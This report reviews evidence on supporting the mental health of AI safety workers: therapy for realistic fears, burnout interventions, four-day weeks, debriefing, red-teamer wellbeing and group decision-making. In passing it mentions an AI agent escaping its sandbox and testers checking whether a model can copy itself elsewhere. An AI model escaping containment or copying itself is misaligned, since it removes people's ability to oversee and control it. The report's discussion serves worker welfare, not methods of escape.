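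A client learns to notice a frightening thought as a thought, to let the feeling stay without fighting it, and to choose her next action according to her values. The policy analyst who cries when she imagines her daughter at thirty might notice that the image has come back. She would feel sad, without arguing with herself about whether her daughter will reach thirty, and carry on reading the bedtime story because she values being with her daughter.

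Accepting that something bad may happen is compatible with trying to prevent it, though "acceptance" can sound like giving up. Greenberg gave the example of a patient who will probably die within a year but has a small chance of survival if she follows her treatment exactly. She can accept that she may die and still take every pill. If she insisted that everything would be fine, she might skip some, and she would have to keep pushing away the thought of dying.

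Rodriguez described a similar approach on the podcast. She feels sad about futures where nothing could have prevented a catastrophe, then concentrates on those where her work could make a difference. This is also a sound way to decide where to put effort, so it shouldn't lead her to neglect the danger.

Williams and Samuel make a conceptual case for ACT but do not report a trial. A related programme for young people with climate distress, CliMACT, combines ACT with compassion exercises. It consists of three sessions with a professional and six weeks of smartphone exercises. The trial registry ISRCTN lists a full trial as recruiting. According to the registry entry, an earlier study showed that the programme was feasible, but evidence that it works is still lacking.

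### Randomised trials for climate distress

The most relevant completed trial is Swedish. Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) recruited 60 people aged 23 to 73 and randomly assigned half of them to eight weeks of CBT over the internet, with support from a therapist. The treatment was tailored to each person. The other half went on a waiting list. The treated group did better on these measures:

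| Measure | Difference between groups (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Depression | 0.87 |
| Quality of life | 0.79 |
| Climate distress | 0.79 |
| Stress | 0.76 |

These are large effects. A difference of 0.79 means the average treated person had less climate distress than about 79% of the waiting group. But there was no significant difference in insomnia, alcohol use or anxiety, so the treatment may not help people whose main problem is fear.

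With only 30 people in each group, the true effect on climate distress could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.3. The comparison also favored CBT, because people on a waiting list get no attention from a therapist and some may put off helping themselves while they wait. The trial therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from CBT and how much from eight weeks of contact with someone who took the problem seriously. That contact might help an AI safety worker a lot if her friends think she has joined a cult.

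A waiting list also makes it hard to measure lasting benefits. Researchers usually offer the treatment to everyone once the waiting period ends, which leaves no untreated group for comparison. The results above come from a two-month programme, but the threat may last for decades.

Lighter interventions have done less. In *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, Benoit, Lowe and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people aged 14 to 18 to watch one of three 110-second videos. The same teenager appeared in all three, eager to act in one, defeatist in another and neutral in the third. The researchers had expected the positive video to reduce climate anxiety, but it didn't, perhaps because less than two minutes of encouragement is too little.

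*Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* tested art and philosophy sessions for schoolchildren and also found no benefit compared with a control group. The sessions did no apparent harm either, which is some reassurance that talking about a frightening subject doesn't make people more afraid. However, the pilot study was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

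The children's anxiety fell during the study whether or not they took part in the art and philosophy sessions. Without a control group, the researchers could easily have concluded that the sessions had caused the drop.

### Does taking action help?

Many people advise those who are afraid of climate change to join others in doing something about it. *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues, 2022), often cited for this advice, surveyed 284 American adults aged 18 to 35. People with more climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, but not among those who took individual action, such as recycling.

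The researchers call activism a "buffer" because the link between climate anxiety and depression is weaker among activists, which doesn't mean that activists are happier. Suppose that among non-activists, the average depression score is 5 for those with little climate anxiety and 11 for those with a lot, while among activists the averages are 8 and 9. High anxiety then goes with 1 extra point of depression among activists and 6 among non-activists, but activists with little anxiety are more depressed than non-activists with little anxiety.

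Schwartz and colleagues questioned people only once, so the pattern could also have arisen because anxious people gave up campaigning when they became depressed. Their sample was also unusual, since 79% were women and more than half were graduate students. About 29% had probable major depression, far more than Greenberg found among people working on high-impact problems.

Other surveys are less encouraging. In *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, the more active group felt more able to make a difference but had worse mental health than the less active group, though this too was a single survey.

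In the year-long British study described earlier, *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action*, climate distress rose in the first six months while general symptoms of depression and anxiety fell compared with those of the control group. The rise in climate distress came from activists, not from people who volunteered on local environmental projects. The second survey took place during the hottest year on record, when some British activists faced long prison sentences, and these events may explain some of the rise. A stronger sense of connection to other people statistically accounted for about 13% of the link between action and later wellbeing.

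AI safety workers already act on the danger for a living, so telling them to take action adds nothing. But if company is part of what helps, a researcher who works alone on a grant might benefit from a shared office or a weekly meeting with people who do similar work. *Nature‐Based and Community‐Level Responses to Climate Distress in Young People* (Bhupati, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a review of programmes, offers some support for this. It concluded that participants found programmes most effective when they could express their feelings, connect with others and spend time in nature. But 10 of the 11 studies relied entirely on interviews, discussions and similar material, so they show what participants valued rather than how much they improved.

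### People with cancer

Fear of cancer recurrence is one of the closest clinical parallels to fear of AI, because the danger is real and no therapist can honestly promise a patient that the disease won't come back. It has also been studied in far more trials than fear of AI has.

In 2019 Nina Tauber and colleagues combined 23 controlled trials of psychological treatments for fear of cancer recurrence. After treatment, patients were 0.33 standard deviations less afraid than the comparison group, and most of the benefit remained at later follow-ups (0.28). This effect is small, and means that the average treated patient was less afraid than about 63% of the comparison group.

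Effects differed by type of therapy, as Greenberg's argument would predict. Traditional CBT, which concentrates on what people think, had an average effect of 0.24. Newer therapies, including ACT and mindfulness, try to change how people respond to their thoughts and had an average effect of 0.42. Patients were not randomly assigned between the two types, so differences between the trials could account for some of the gap. This comparison is still the best evidence that therapists can reduce a realistic fear without disputing it.

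Therapy can also help people who know they are likely to die. In a 2018 trial led by Gary Rodin, 305 patients with advanced cancer received either usual care alone or usual care plus a few sessions of therapy about their symptoms, relationships, sense of meaning and mortality. After six months, the patients who had therapy were 0.29 standard deviations less depressed than those who had usual care alone, even though nothing in the therapy made them less likely to die.

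Cancer care also offers a model for checking the news. A patient who feels for lumps ten times a day can agree with her doctor to do one careful examination a month and have regular scans. She still watches for cancer but no longer spends every day looking for it. An AI safety worker could similarly check incident reports at set times.

The comparison with cancer patients is imperfect. A cancer patient can get some idea of her odds, and a clear scan can reassure her. AI safety workers have no equivalent, and experts' estimates of the odds of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Friends also sympathise with a cancer patient without asking her to justify her fear. On the other hand, AI safety workers are mostly young and healthy, and they aren't recovering from chemotherapy. It is sensible to expect an effect nearer to the 0.33 found in the cancer trials than to the 0.79 found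 in a single small trial that used a waiting list for comparison.

### Rethink Wellbeing's peer-guided groups

Rethink Wellbeing runs CBT Lab, a programme in which people in effective altruism learn CBT in peer-guided groups. It has been adapting the programme to problems that AI safety workers often report, such as burnout and work stress. In August 2026 its operations lead wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people in AI safety would be among the main audiences for the next round, planned for November. The programme was free because the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund was paying for it.

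The operations lead also wrote that earlier rounds suggested the programme could "potentially" raise productivity by four to eight hours a week. Participants in those rounds were drawn from ambitious altruists more broadly, not specifically from AI safety. In the comment, the lead did not mention a control group, the number of participants or how the hours were measured.

Without a control group, a gain of this size could appear even if the programme did nothing. Suppose a researcher usually manages 30 productive hours a week but drops to 25 in a bad month, which is when she is most likely to sign up. Two months later she is back to 30, as she would have been anyway, but the programme appears to have added five hours. People who dislike a programme also tend to leave before the final questionnaire, and those who stay may feel grateful to the peers who ran it, both of which could inflate the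 reported gain.

The figure also looks high next to the earlier estimate of lost output, which implied that each affected worker loses about five hours a week. A programme that restored four to eight hours would recover nearly all of that loss or more than all of it. People who sign up may be worse off than average and so have more room to improve, but a typical course of therapy doesn't come close to curing everyone.

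The groups may still work. CBT has helped many people with depression and anxiety, and a peer group also provides company. A free programme that takes a few hours a week can be worth trying even if it restores only one hour a week.

Rethink Wellbeing could test its claim by randomly assigning applicants to start now or in three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, it would need about 63 people in each group if the effect is 0.5 standard deviations, and about 144 if it is 0.33. Both groups should record their working hours as they go, and someone who doesn't know who is in which group could judge a sample of their work. Recruiting enough people may be the hardest part, since the operations lead wrote that many who could benefit never hear about the programme.

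### How much worry is useful?

An AI safety worker may not want to be calm, because she thinks that fear keeps her working or that a calm person would miss the warning signs. David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise CBT, found that some patients resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to remove a feeling they valued. According to Greenberg, Burns asks such patients to imagine a dial that controls the feeling and to choose where to set it. Rodriguez tried this with her own fear and said she would turn the dial far down, but not to zero.

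The exercise is useful because it shifts attention from whether fear is justified to how much of it helps. Greenberg also points out that strong emotions normally come in waves. Someone whose parent has just died may eat breakfast without thinking about it and be crying by the afternoon. An hour of alarm is useful if it leads a tester to recheck a sandbox, but at three in the morning, when she can't check anything, the same alarm only keeps her awake.

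Climate research gives some idea of whether people would act less if they worried less. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies with 34,206 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between anxiety and action. The correlation was stronger for public and collective action, such as activism (0.36), than for private habits (0.22). Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some groups more anxious people may do less.

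Suppose, pessimistically, that the 0.24 correlation between anxiety and action arises entirely because anxiety causes action. If therapy lowered anxiety by 0.79 standard deviations, as the Swedish treatment did for climate distress, action would fall by about 0.19 standard deviations (0.24 × 0.79), a small loss. Collective action would fall by about 0.28.

Lindhe and colleagues concluded that their treatment reduced distress without reducing green behaviour, because the two groups did not differ significantly. But with 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 or more, and detecting a fall of 0.19 would take more than 400 per group. The trial is good evidence that treated people didn't stop caring about the climate, but it can't rule out a small loss of motivation.

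The true loss is probably smaller than 0.19, because people who care deeply about the climate are likely to be both more anxious and more active. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* linked concern to both household habits and activism, and anxiety accounted for only part of that link.

Hardly anyone has studied whether calmer people become less alert. Studies of recycling and protest measure effort, but an AI tester also has to notice when something is wrong. Researchers could give testers transcripts with a few dangerous behaviours hidden in them, before and after treatment, and compare their results with those of untreated colleagues. They should count false alarms as well as misses, because a frightened tester may catch every real problem by flagging everything, and her colleagues would soon start ignoring her warnings.

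For now, workers have little reason to refuse treatment for fear of becoming careless. The possible loss of motivation looks small, and someone who sleeps properly may notice more. For a worker who wants help, the best-supported choice is a therapist who will work on rumination, checking and avoidance rather than spend the sessions debating AI. The table below lists the main options from strongest to weakest evidence, with the most direct evidence first where the strength is similar.

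| Method | Main evidence | How directly it applies to AI safety workers | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy for a realistic fear of illness or death | Many controlled trials with cancer patients, with small average benefits | Indirect: the fear is realistic, but it concerns one person's illness | Fairly strong |
| Online CBT with a therapist | One randomised trial for climate distress, with large effects and 60 participants (Lindhe and colleagues) | Fairly direct: a shared threat, but mostly not the participants' job | Limited |
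| Peer-guided CBT groups | Rethink Wellbeing's claim of four to eight hours gained a week, with no control group mentioned | Very direct: ambitious altruists, with AI safety workers as the next audience | Weak |
| ACT for distress about a global threat | A conceptual case (Williams and Samuel), some support from cancer trials, and a climate trial in progress | Fairly direct | Weak |
| Collective action | Surveys with mixed results and a year-long study without random assignment | Fairly direct, though AI safety workers already act on the danger | Weak |
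| Limits on news and planned rest | Greenberg's advice, based on therapy for other fears | Aimed at this group, but untested in it | Very weak |
| Short encouraging videos | A randomised trial with 1,039 teenagers found no fall in climate anxiety (Benoit and colleagues) | Indirect | Evidence against a benefit |

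## What can employers and funders do that works?

An employer can offer a worn-out researcher a meditation course or give her fewer projects. The best evidence on which helps more comes from studies of doctors, who, like many AI safety workers, work long hours on problems where mistakes can be fatal. But few doctors expect what they work on to kill everyone they know, so these studies are a better guide to overwork than to dread of extinction.

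### Changing the person or changing the job

*Interventions to prevent and reduce physician burnout* (West, Dyrbye and colleagues, 2016) combined 52 studies with a total of 3,630 doctors. In the 14 studies that reported an overall burnout rate, the average rate fell from 54% to 44%. Changes to the job lowered this rate more than programmes for individuals did, but the two improved exhaustion and depersonalisation scores about equally.

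Only three of the 15 randomised trials in the review tested changes to the job. Much of the other evidence came from limits on US trainee doctors' working hours, after which their burnout rate fell from 62% to 50%. Most of the non-randomised studies in the review had no separate control group, which weakens this evidence.

*Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) included only studies with a comparison group. Across 20 comparisons and 1,550 doctors, changes to the job reduced burnout by 0.45 standard deviations, and programmes for individuals, such as mindfulness or communication training, reduced it by 0.18. The average doctor whose job changed was less burned out than about 67% of the comparison group, compared with 57% for the average doctor in an individual programme.

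This favours changing the job, but only eight of the 20 comparisons tested that, and the difference could still be partly luck. The two reviews also classified programmes differently. In one trial at the Mayo Clinic, doctors met in discussion groups every two weeks, with a paid hour to attend. West and colleagues counted this as a programme for individuals, while Panagioti and colleagues counted it as a change to the job. The paid hour may matter as much as the discussion, because a course that people must fit into their evenings adds to their workload.

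Programmes for individuals look somewhat better in more recent trials. In 2023 Sietske Tamminga and colleagues reviewed 117 studies of such programmes for health workers. In the first three months, programmes that focused on people's thoughts and feelings reduced stress by 0.37 standard deviations, and programmes that drew attention away from stress, such as exercise or relaxation, reduced it by 0.55. The reviewers had little confidence in these figures because many of the trials were weak.

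Changing the job also has limits. *Psychosocial interventions for managing occupational stress and burnout among medical doctors* points out that hospitals cannot remove life-and-death situations from medicine. Similarly, an AI safety organisation can halve a researcher's workload, but she may still find AI just as frightening.

### Do wellbeing programmes help ordinary employees?

In *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*, William Fleming (2024) analysed a survey of 46,336 British workers in 233 organisations. Workers who had used programmes such as resilience training, mindfulness and wellbeing apps were no better off on several measures of wellbeing than workers who had not.

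The survey questioned people only once, so it could have missed a real benefit if those who took part in programs were worse off to begin with. Suppose staff at a company rate their wellbeing at 70 out of 100 on average, but those who sign up for a stress course start at 60. If the course raises them to 70, a survey afterwards will show no difference between them and their colleagues, even though the course worked.

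In an earlier analysis of 27,932 workers, *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (2023), Fleming matched participants with similar colleagues in the same organisation. Resilience and stress management training was still associated with slightly worse wellbeing, but the association disappeared when he compared people who reported similar levels of work stress. He therefore thought the training probably had no effect, and that stressed people were more likely to take it. Volunteering was the only activity associated with better wellbeing, though happier people may be more inclined to volunteer.

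If selection is hiding a benefit, the benefit goes to people who were already struggling, so an employer would still have little reason to send everyone on a course. Low attendance also limits the average benefit. Fleming describes a trial of a mindfulness app in which about 13% of the workforce took part. At that rate, a programme that improves participants' wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations raises the average across the organisation by only 0.04 standard deviations.

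This doesn't conflict with the therapy trials described earlier, because a therapist who treats someone for a particular problem over several weeks offers much more than an app.

### Workload and control

Different changes to the job had quite different results in the trials that Panagioti and colleagues combined. In this table, a positive number means less burnout than in the comparison group.

| Change to the job | Reduction in burnout (standard deviations) | Plausible range |
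|---|---|---|
| Separate night shifts in intensive care, instead of one specialist on call all week | 0.95 | 0.11 to 1.79 |
| Better communication and workflow in primary care clinics (two comparisons) | 0.87 and 0.98 | 0.14 to 1.76 |
| Ward rotations of two weeks instead of four | 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Five protected hours for sleep at night | 0.24 | −0.21 to 0.69 |
| Paid time for discussion groups | 0.22 | −0.23 to 0.67 |
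| Overnight shifts of 12 hours instead of 16 or 24 | 0.10 | −0.59 to 0.79 |

The largest effects come from small trials and are very uncertain. The result for shorter rotations is the most precise, but junior doctors and students thought that senior doctors who stayed for only two weeks were less able to assess them fairly. West and colleagues also found four studies in which limiting trainees' hours had drawbacks, including worse ratings of the trainees' skills or of patient care. An AI safety team that rotates its staff could likewise lose track of a half-finished investigation at each handover.

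The evidence for control over work is weaker. In Fleming's earlier analysis, workers who understood their duties and could decide how to do their tasks had much higher wellbeing, and those who faced unrealistic time pressure or bullying had lower wellbeing. Being able to choose one's hours or work from home made less difference. These links also come from a single survey, and unhappy workers may be more likely to judge the same deadline unrealistic.

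Training managers to respond to mental health problems is popular but has been tested little. Fleming criticises a British government review for relying on one trial in the Australian fire service. The trained group had only 44 managers, the key results were not statistically significant, and firefighters face dangers that office workers don't. A trained manager who can't move a deadline may still be able to do little more than listen.

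### A shorter week at full pay

The largest study of the four-day week followed 2,896 people at 141 companies in six countries. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* (2025), each company first had about eight weeks to cut wasted time, such as unnecessary meetings. After six months of shorter hours, employees reported less burnout and better mental health. Their wellbeing was still high after a year, and more than 90% of the companies kept the arrangement.

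*Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* (Armitage, Souter and colleagues, 2026) adds that 285 employees whose hours stayed the same did not improve. People whose hours fell further also improved more, as we would expect if the shorter hours were responsible. But the companies had volunteered, and employees who wanted to keep their day off had a reason to give favourable answers.

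Other evidence is mostly positive but limited. Utzet, Soler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, found 15 studies and reports on shorter hours at full pay. Only two were randomised, and there was little evidence on long-term effects. *Beyond the Hype* had earlier found only one study in which shorter hours reduced emotional exhaustion, and that study covered 28 Swedish social workers. In interviews, social workers in that project said they recovered better but found emergencies as stressful as before.

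An AI safety organisation could try a four-day week at fairly low risk, since it could return to five days if the work suffered. It would need to check how many hours people work, because someone who feels guilty about resting may spend her free Friday reading papers at home and work as much as before.

### Why employers should not hold compulsory debriefings

After a frightening incident, an employer may want to gather staff to talk through what happened and how they feel. Psychologists developed a formal version of this for emergency workers, which they hoped would prevent PTSD. It is usually a single session held soon after a traumatic event.

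A single session of individual debriefing after a traumatic event doesn't appear to prevent PTSD or reduce distress, according to a 2002 review of 15 trials by Suzanna Rose and colleagues. In a 1997 trial that Jonathan Bisson led with burn patients, 26% of those who were debriefed had PTSD 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who were not. The debriefed patients had worse burns and more distress to begin with, which could explain some of the gap. But in a trial with road accident survivors, people with strong early symptoms recovered if they had no debriefing, while those who had it were still troubled three years later.

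Debriefing, in which people go over a traumatic event in detail, may interrupt a recovery that would have happened anyway. British clinical guidelines now advise clinicians not to offer it to prevent PTSD.

The people in these trials had been through something terrible themselves, unlike a policy analyst who reads that an AI agent has escaped its sandbox. Talking about the news over lunch is unlikely to hurt her, but her employer has no good reason to make her describe her feelings to a facilitator. The employer would do better to explain what happened, offer staff time off, and check on them a few weeks later. Anyone who still has nightmares by then should see a therapist who treats trauma.

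The evidence for regular meetings to discuss work stress is inconclusive. In two of the trials that Panagioti and colleagues combined, such meetings had no measurable effect on burnout among new doctors. One trial held three one-hour sessions for 31 first-year doctors, and the other held 18 discussion groups. Both were too small to rule out a useful benefit.

### People who test AI models for harmful behaviour

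Red-teamers test an AI model by pretending to be malicious users and trying to make it produce something harmful. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is harder on people than reviewing harmful material, because red-teamers help to create it. For example, a red-teamer might spend a day writing as a white supremacist to find out whether a model will produce racist propaganda. When she succeeds, she has to record the result and start again.

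Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. Confidentiality agreements can stop them from talking about what they found, and many work on contracts without health insurance. Knowing that the victim isn't real may not fully protect them. In a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed physical signs of stress even when they communicated with her only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her.

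Pendse and colleagues borrow protective practices from other jobs:

| Practice | Who uses it | What an AI tester could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping out of a role | Actors | Use a separate account for testing and log out of it afterwards |
| Varying the cases | Social workers and therapists | Alternate between disturbing and ordinary projects |
| Watching for signs of overexposure | Conflict photographers | Note changes in sleep, drinking or mood, and stop earlier when they appear |
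| Weakening the material | Content moderators | Shrink images and mute the sound |
| Talking to colleagues | Content moderators | Meet paid peer supporters who have done similar work |

Pendse and colleagues report no trial of any of these with AI testers. A survey of content moderators provides some evidence for the last one. Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, and so were those whose employer made mental health services available. Moderators who used the services were not significantly less distressed, but this comparison has the same selection problem as Fleming's research, because people usually see a counsellor when they feel bad.

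Actors also use the word "debriefing" for discussing how it felt to play a part. These discussions differ from the sessions in the trauma trials, but those trials are a good reason to keep this kind of debriefing voluntary until someone has tested it.

Most AI safety workers don't do this kind of testing. Someone who checks whether a model can copy itself to another computer may never see a disturbing image, and separate accounts won't help her if she fears the test's result. Varying the work might help both kinds of tester.

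### What the field offers now

AI companies have said a little about how they treat outside testers. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI has written that red-teamers should have mental health resources, fair pay and enough information to consent to the work. Anthropic measured its testers' wellbeing in one project and found that they generally felt positive about the tasks. Neither statement shows how many testers used any support or whether it helped them.

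Support elsewhere in the field seems patchy. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists services that its author thought should exist but didn't know of. They include regular sessions during training fellowships, support inside organisations and free services for anyone in the field. The author guessed that all of this would cost funders about $300,000.

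That would be cheap but wouldn't buy much therapy. Divided among the roughly 1,100 full-time workers at dedicated organisations, it comes to about $273 each, or less than two sessions if a session costs $150. If only a fifth of them used it, each could have about nine sessions, enough for a short course of treatment. Fellows would need additional money.

The same post suggests that in-house support could help people "anti-catastrophise", since some scenarios become disastrous only if many things go wrong. This could help a newcomer who treats every scenario as equally likely. It would be less appropriate at an AI company, where the employer benefits if staff worry less. A counsellor there might calm someone with a valid objection to a release. Some content moderators avoided counsellors because they feared what they said would reach their employer. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend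 clearly separating the people who provide support from the company.

The Frontier Therapist Network aims to make suitable therapists easier to find. Ramaiz, a clinician, announced it in December 2026 in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*. The network plans to teach licensed clinicians about the field in two free online classes, on 2 and 9 January 2027, and then publish a directory of those who finish. Ramaiz hopes to train a new group every month and is looking mainly for therapists in California, New York and London. AI workers can nominate therapists.

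### Should a therapist already know the field?

Ramaiz argues that AI workers often spend their first few therapy sessions explaining their job, which leaves them feeling disconnected. If an employer pays for six sessions and the client spends two explaining what AI alignment is, a third of the treatment is lost. A therapist who knows the field is also less likely to mistake a common professional opinion for a delusion, or to offer reassurance that the client has heard many times before.

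A therapist who shares the field's assumptions may fail to question them. Suppose a researcher says she can't take a holiday because AI will surpass humans within two years. A therapist who believes the same thing may accept her reasoning and help her cope with exhaustion. One who knows nothing about AI might ask what would happen if she took a week off, and the researcher might realise she has no answer. A specialist may also be quick to blame AI for a low mood that comes from a divorce or an expiring contract.

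Because the field is small, a therapist's ties to it can also cause trouble. A therapist who treats several people at one organisation may hear about the same quarrel from both sides, and one who depends on referrals from the community may hesitate to challenge its habits.

Research on matching clients with therapists of the same race or ethnicity suggests that familiarity affects which therapist people choose more than how much they improve. A 2011 meta-analysis by Raquel Cabral and Timothy Smith found that clients clearly preferred a matched therapist (an effect size of 0.63) and rated matched therapists somewhat more highly (0.32), but their treatment went only slightly better (0.09). People may similarly overestimate how much a therapist's knowledge of AI will help them, though sharing a background is different from having specialist knowledge.

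It may still get them to start treatment, which can't work otherwise. The best arrangement is probably a good general therapist who knows enough to follow the conversation. Two online classes could teach that knowledge, though they can't make a poor therapist good. A client could also bring a one-page description of her job to the first session. To find out whether its training matters, the network could randomly assign willing clients either to therapists who have taken the classes or to therapists who are waiting to take them.

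### Deadlines, short grants and praise for overwork

The strain reported at the UK AI Security Institute came partly from intensive testing before model releases. Employers of AI testers don't control release dates, and offering staff a meditation course wouldn't change the schedule. But they can negotiate a minimum testing period with AI companies, and decide in advance which tests to drop if a model arrives late. Deciding in advance is useful even if the companies refuse, because managers can choose what to cut before they are under time pressure.

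The organisation could also split its testers into two teams that take turns. Suppose a major model comes out every eight weeks and needs three weeks of intense work. If everyone tests every model, they spend three-eighths of the year in a rush. Taking turns halves that time for each team. But half as many people then test each model, so the organisation must hire more testers or run fewer tests. The studies of doctors also suggest planning handovers carefully.

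Funders can lengthen grants more easily than employers can change release dates. A researcher who spends a month applying for each six-month grant loses about 17% of her working time, compared with about 4% if each grant lasted two years. Nobody seems to have tested whether longer grants reduce burnout, but Pendse and colleagues found that insecure contracts were a common obstacle to safer working conditions in the jobs they studied.

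Long grants make it harder for funders to stop supporting weak projects. Funders could instead promise two years of support with a review after the first, and pay for three more months if they decide to stop. Even a funder that can offer only six months of support can tell grantees well before the money runs out whether it will renew. This costs almost nothing and spares grantees weeks of uncertainty.

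Managers can encourage overwork without noticing, by praising it. If a director thanks someone in front of the team for finishing a report at 3 a.m., everyone learns that the director admires working late. The director could ask why the report needed a night's work, and take the next task off that person's list. Managers should also take holidays, since staff who never see a manager rest may not believe they can rest either.

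None of this requires people to care less about AI. In the four-day week study, the companies cut unnecessary work before they cut hours. An AI safety organisation could do the same by dropping the meetings, reports and applications it wouldn't miss.

### Protecting a group's judgment

A distressed team can make poor decisions even if nobody in it is ill. Before discussing a frightening result, each member could privately write down a probability, the reasons for it, and anything the others may not know. The group would then compare and discuss their answers before writing down new estimates.

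Independent estimates are valuable partly because people copy each other. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions several times and let some of them see others' answers. Those students gave more similar answers and became more confident, but as a group they were no more accurate. In an AI safety organisation, a junior engineer who privately puts the chance of some danger at 10% may say 40% after hearing the director say 60%.

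Discussion can still make a group's answers more accurate. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) had 5,180 people write down their own answers to general knowledge questions, then agree on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers. A team would follow the same order if its members made private forecasts before talking.

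Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies in which groups had to find the best answer to a problem. If the crucial facts were divided among the members, groups were eight times less likely to find it than if everyone had all the facts. Written notes might have helped the threatened organisation described earlier, whose director never heard from the engineer who knew the most alarming test was faulty. But the studies were mostly brief experiments with easily checked answers, and a forecast about AI may take decades to check.

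Less evidence supports a waiting period before drastic decisions. In one experiment, Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011) offered people an unfair share of some money. If they rejected it, nobody got anything. Fewer than 20% accepted a low offer straight away, but 60–80% did after waiting about ten minutes. An earlier experiment with a one-hour delay found no such effect. Michael Luca and colleagues (2017) estimated that handgun waiting-period laws reduced gun homicides by about 17%, but buying a gun in anger has little in common with resigning from an AI lab.

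The main drawback of waiting is that some decisions are urgent. A sensible waiting rule would apply only to steps that are hard to reverse, such as closing a programme or moving a team to another project. A director could pause a project, ask everyone for information that might change the plan, and wait two weeks before cancelling it. If an outside deadline makes waiting impossible, she could ask one person who disagrees with her to spend an hour looking for a less drastic option.
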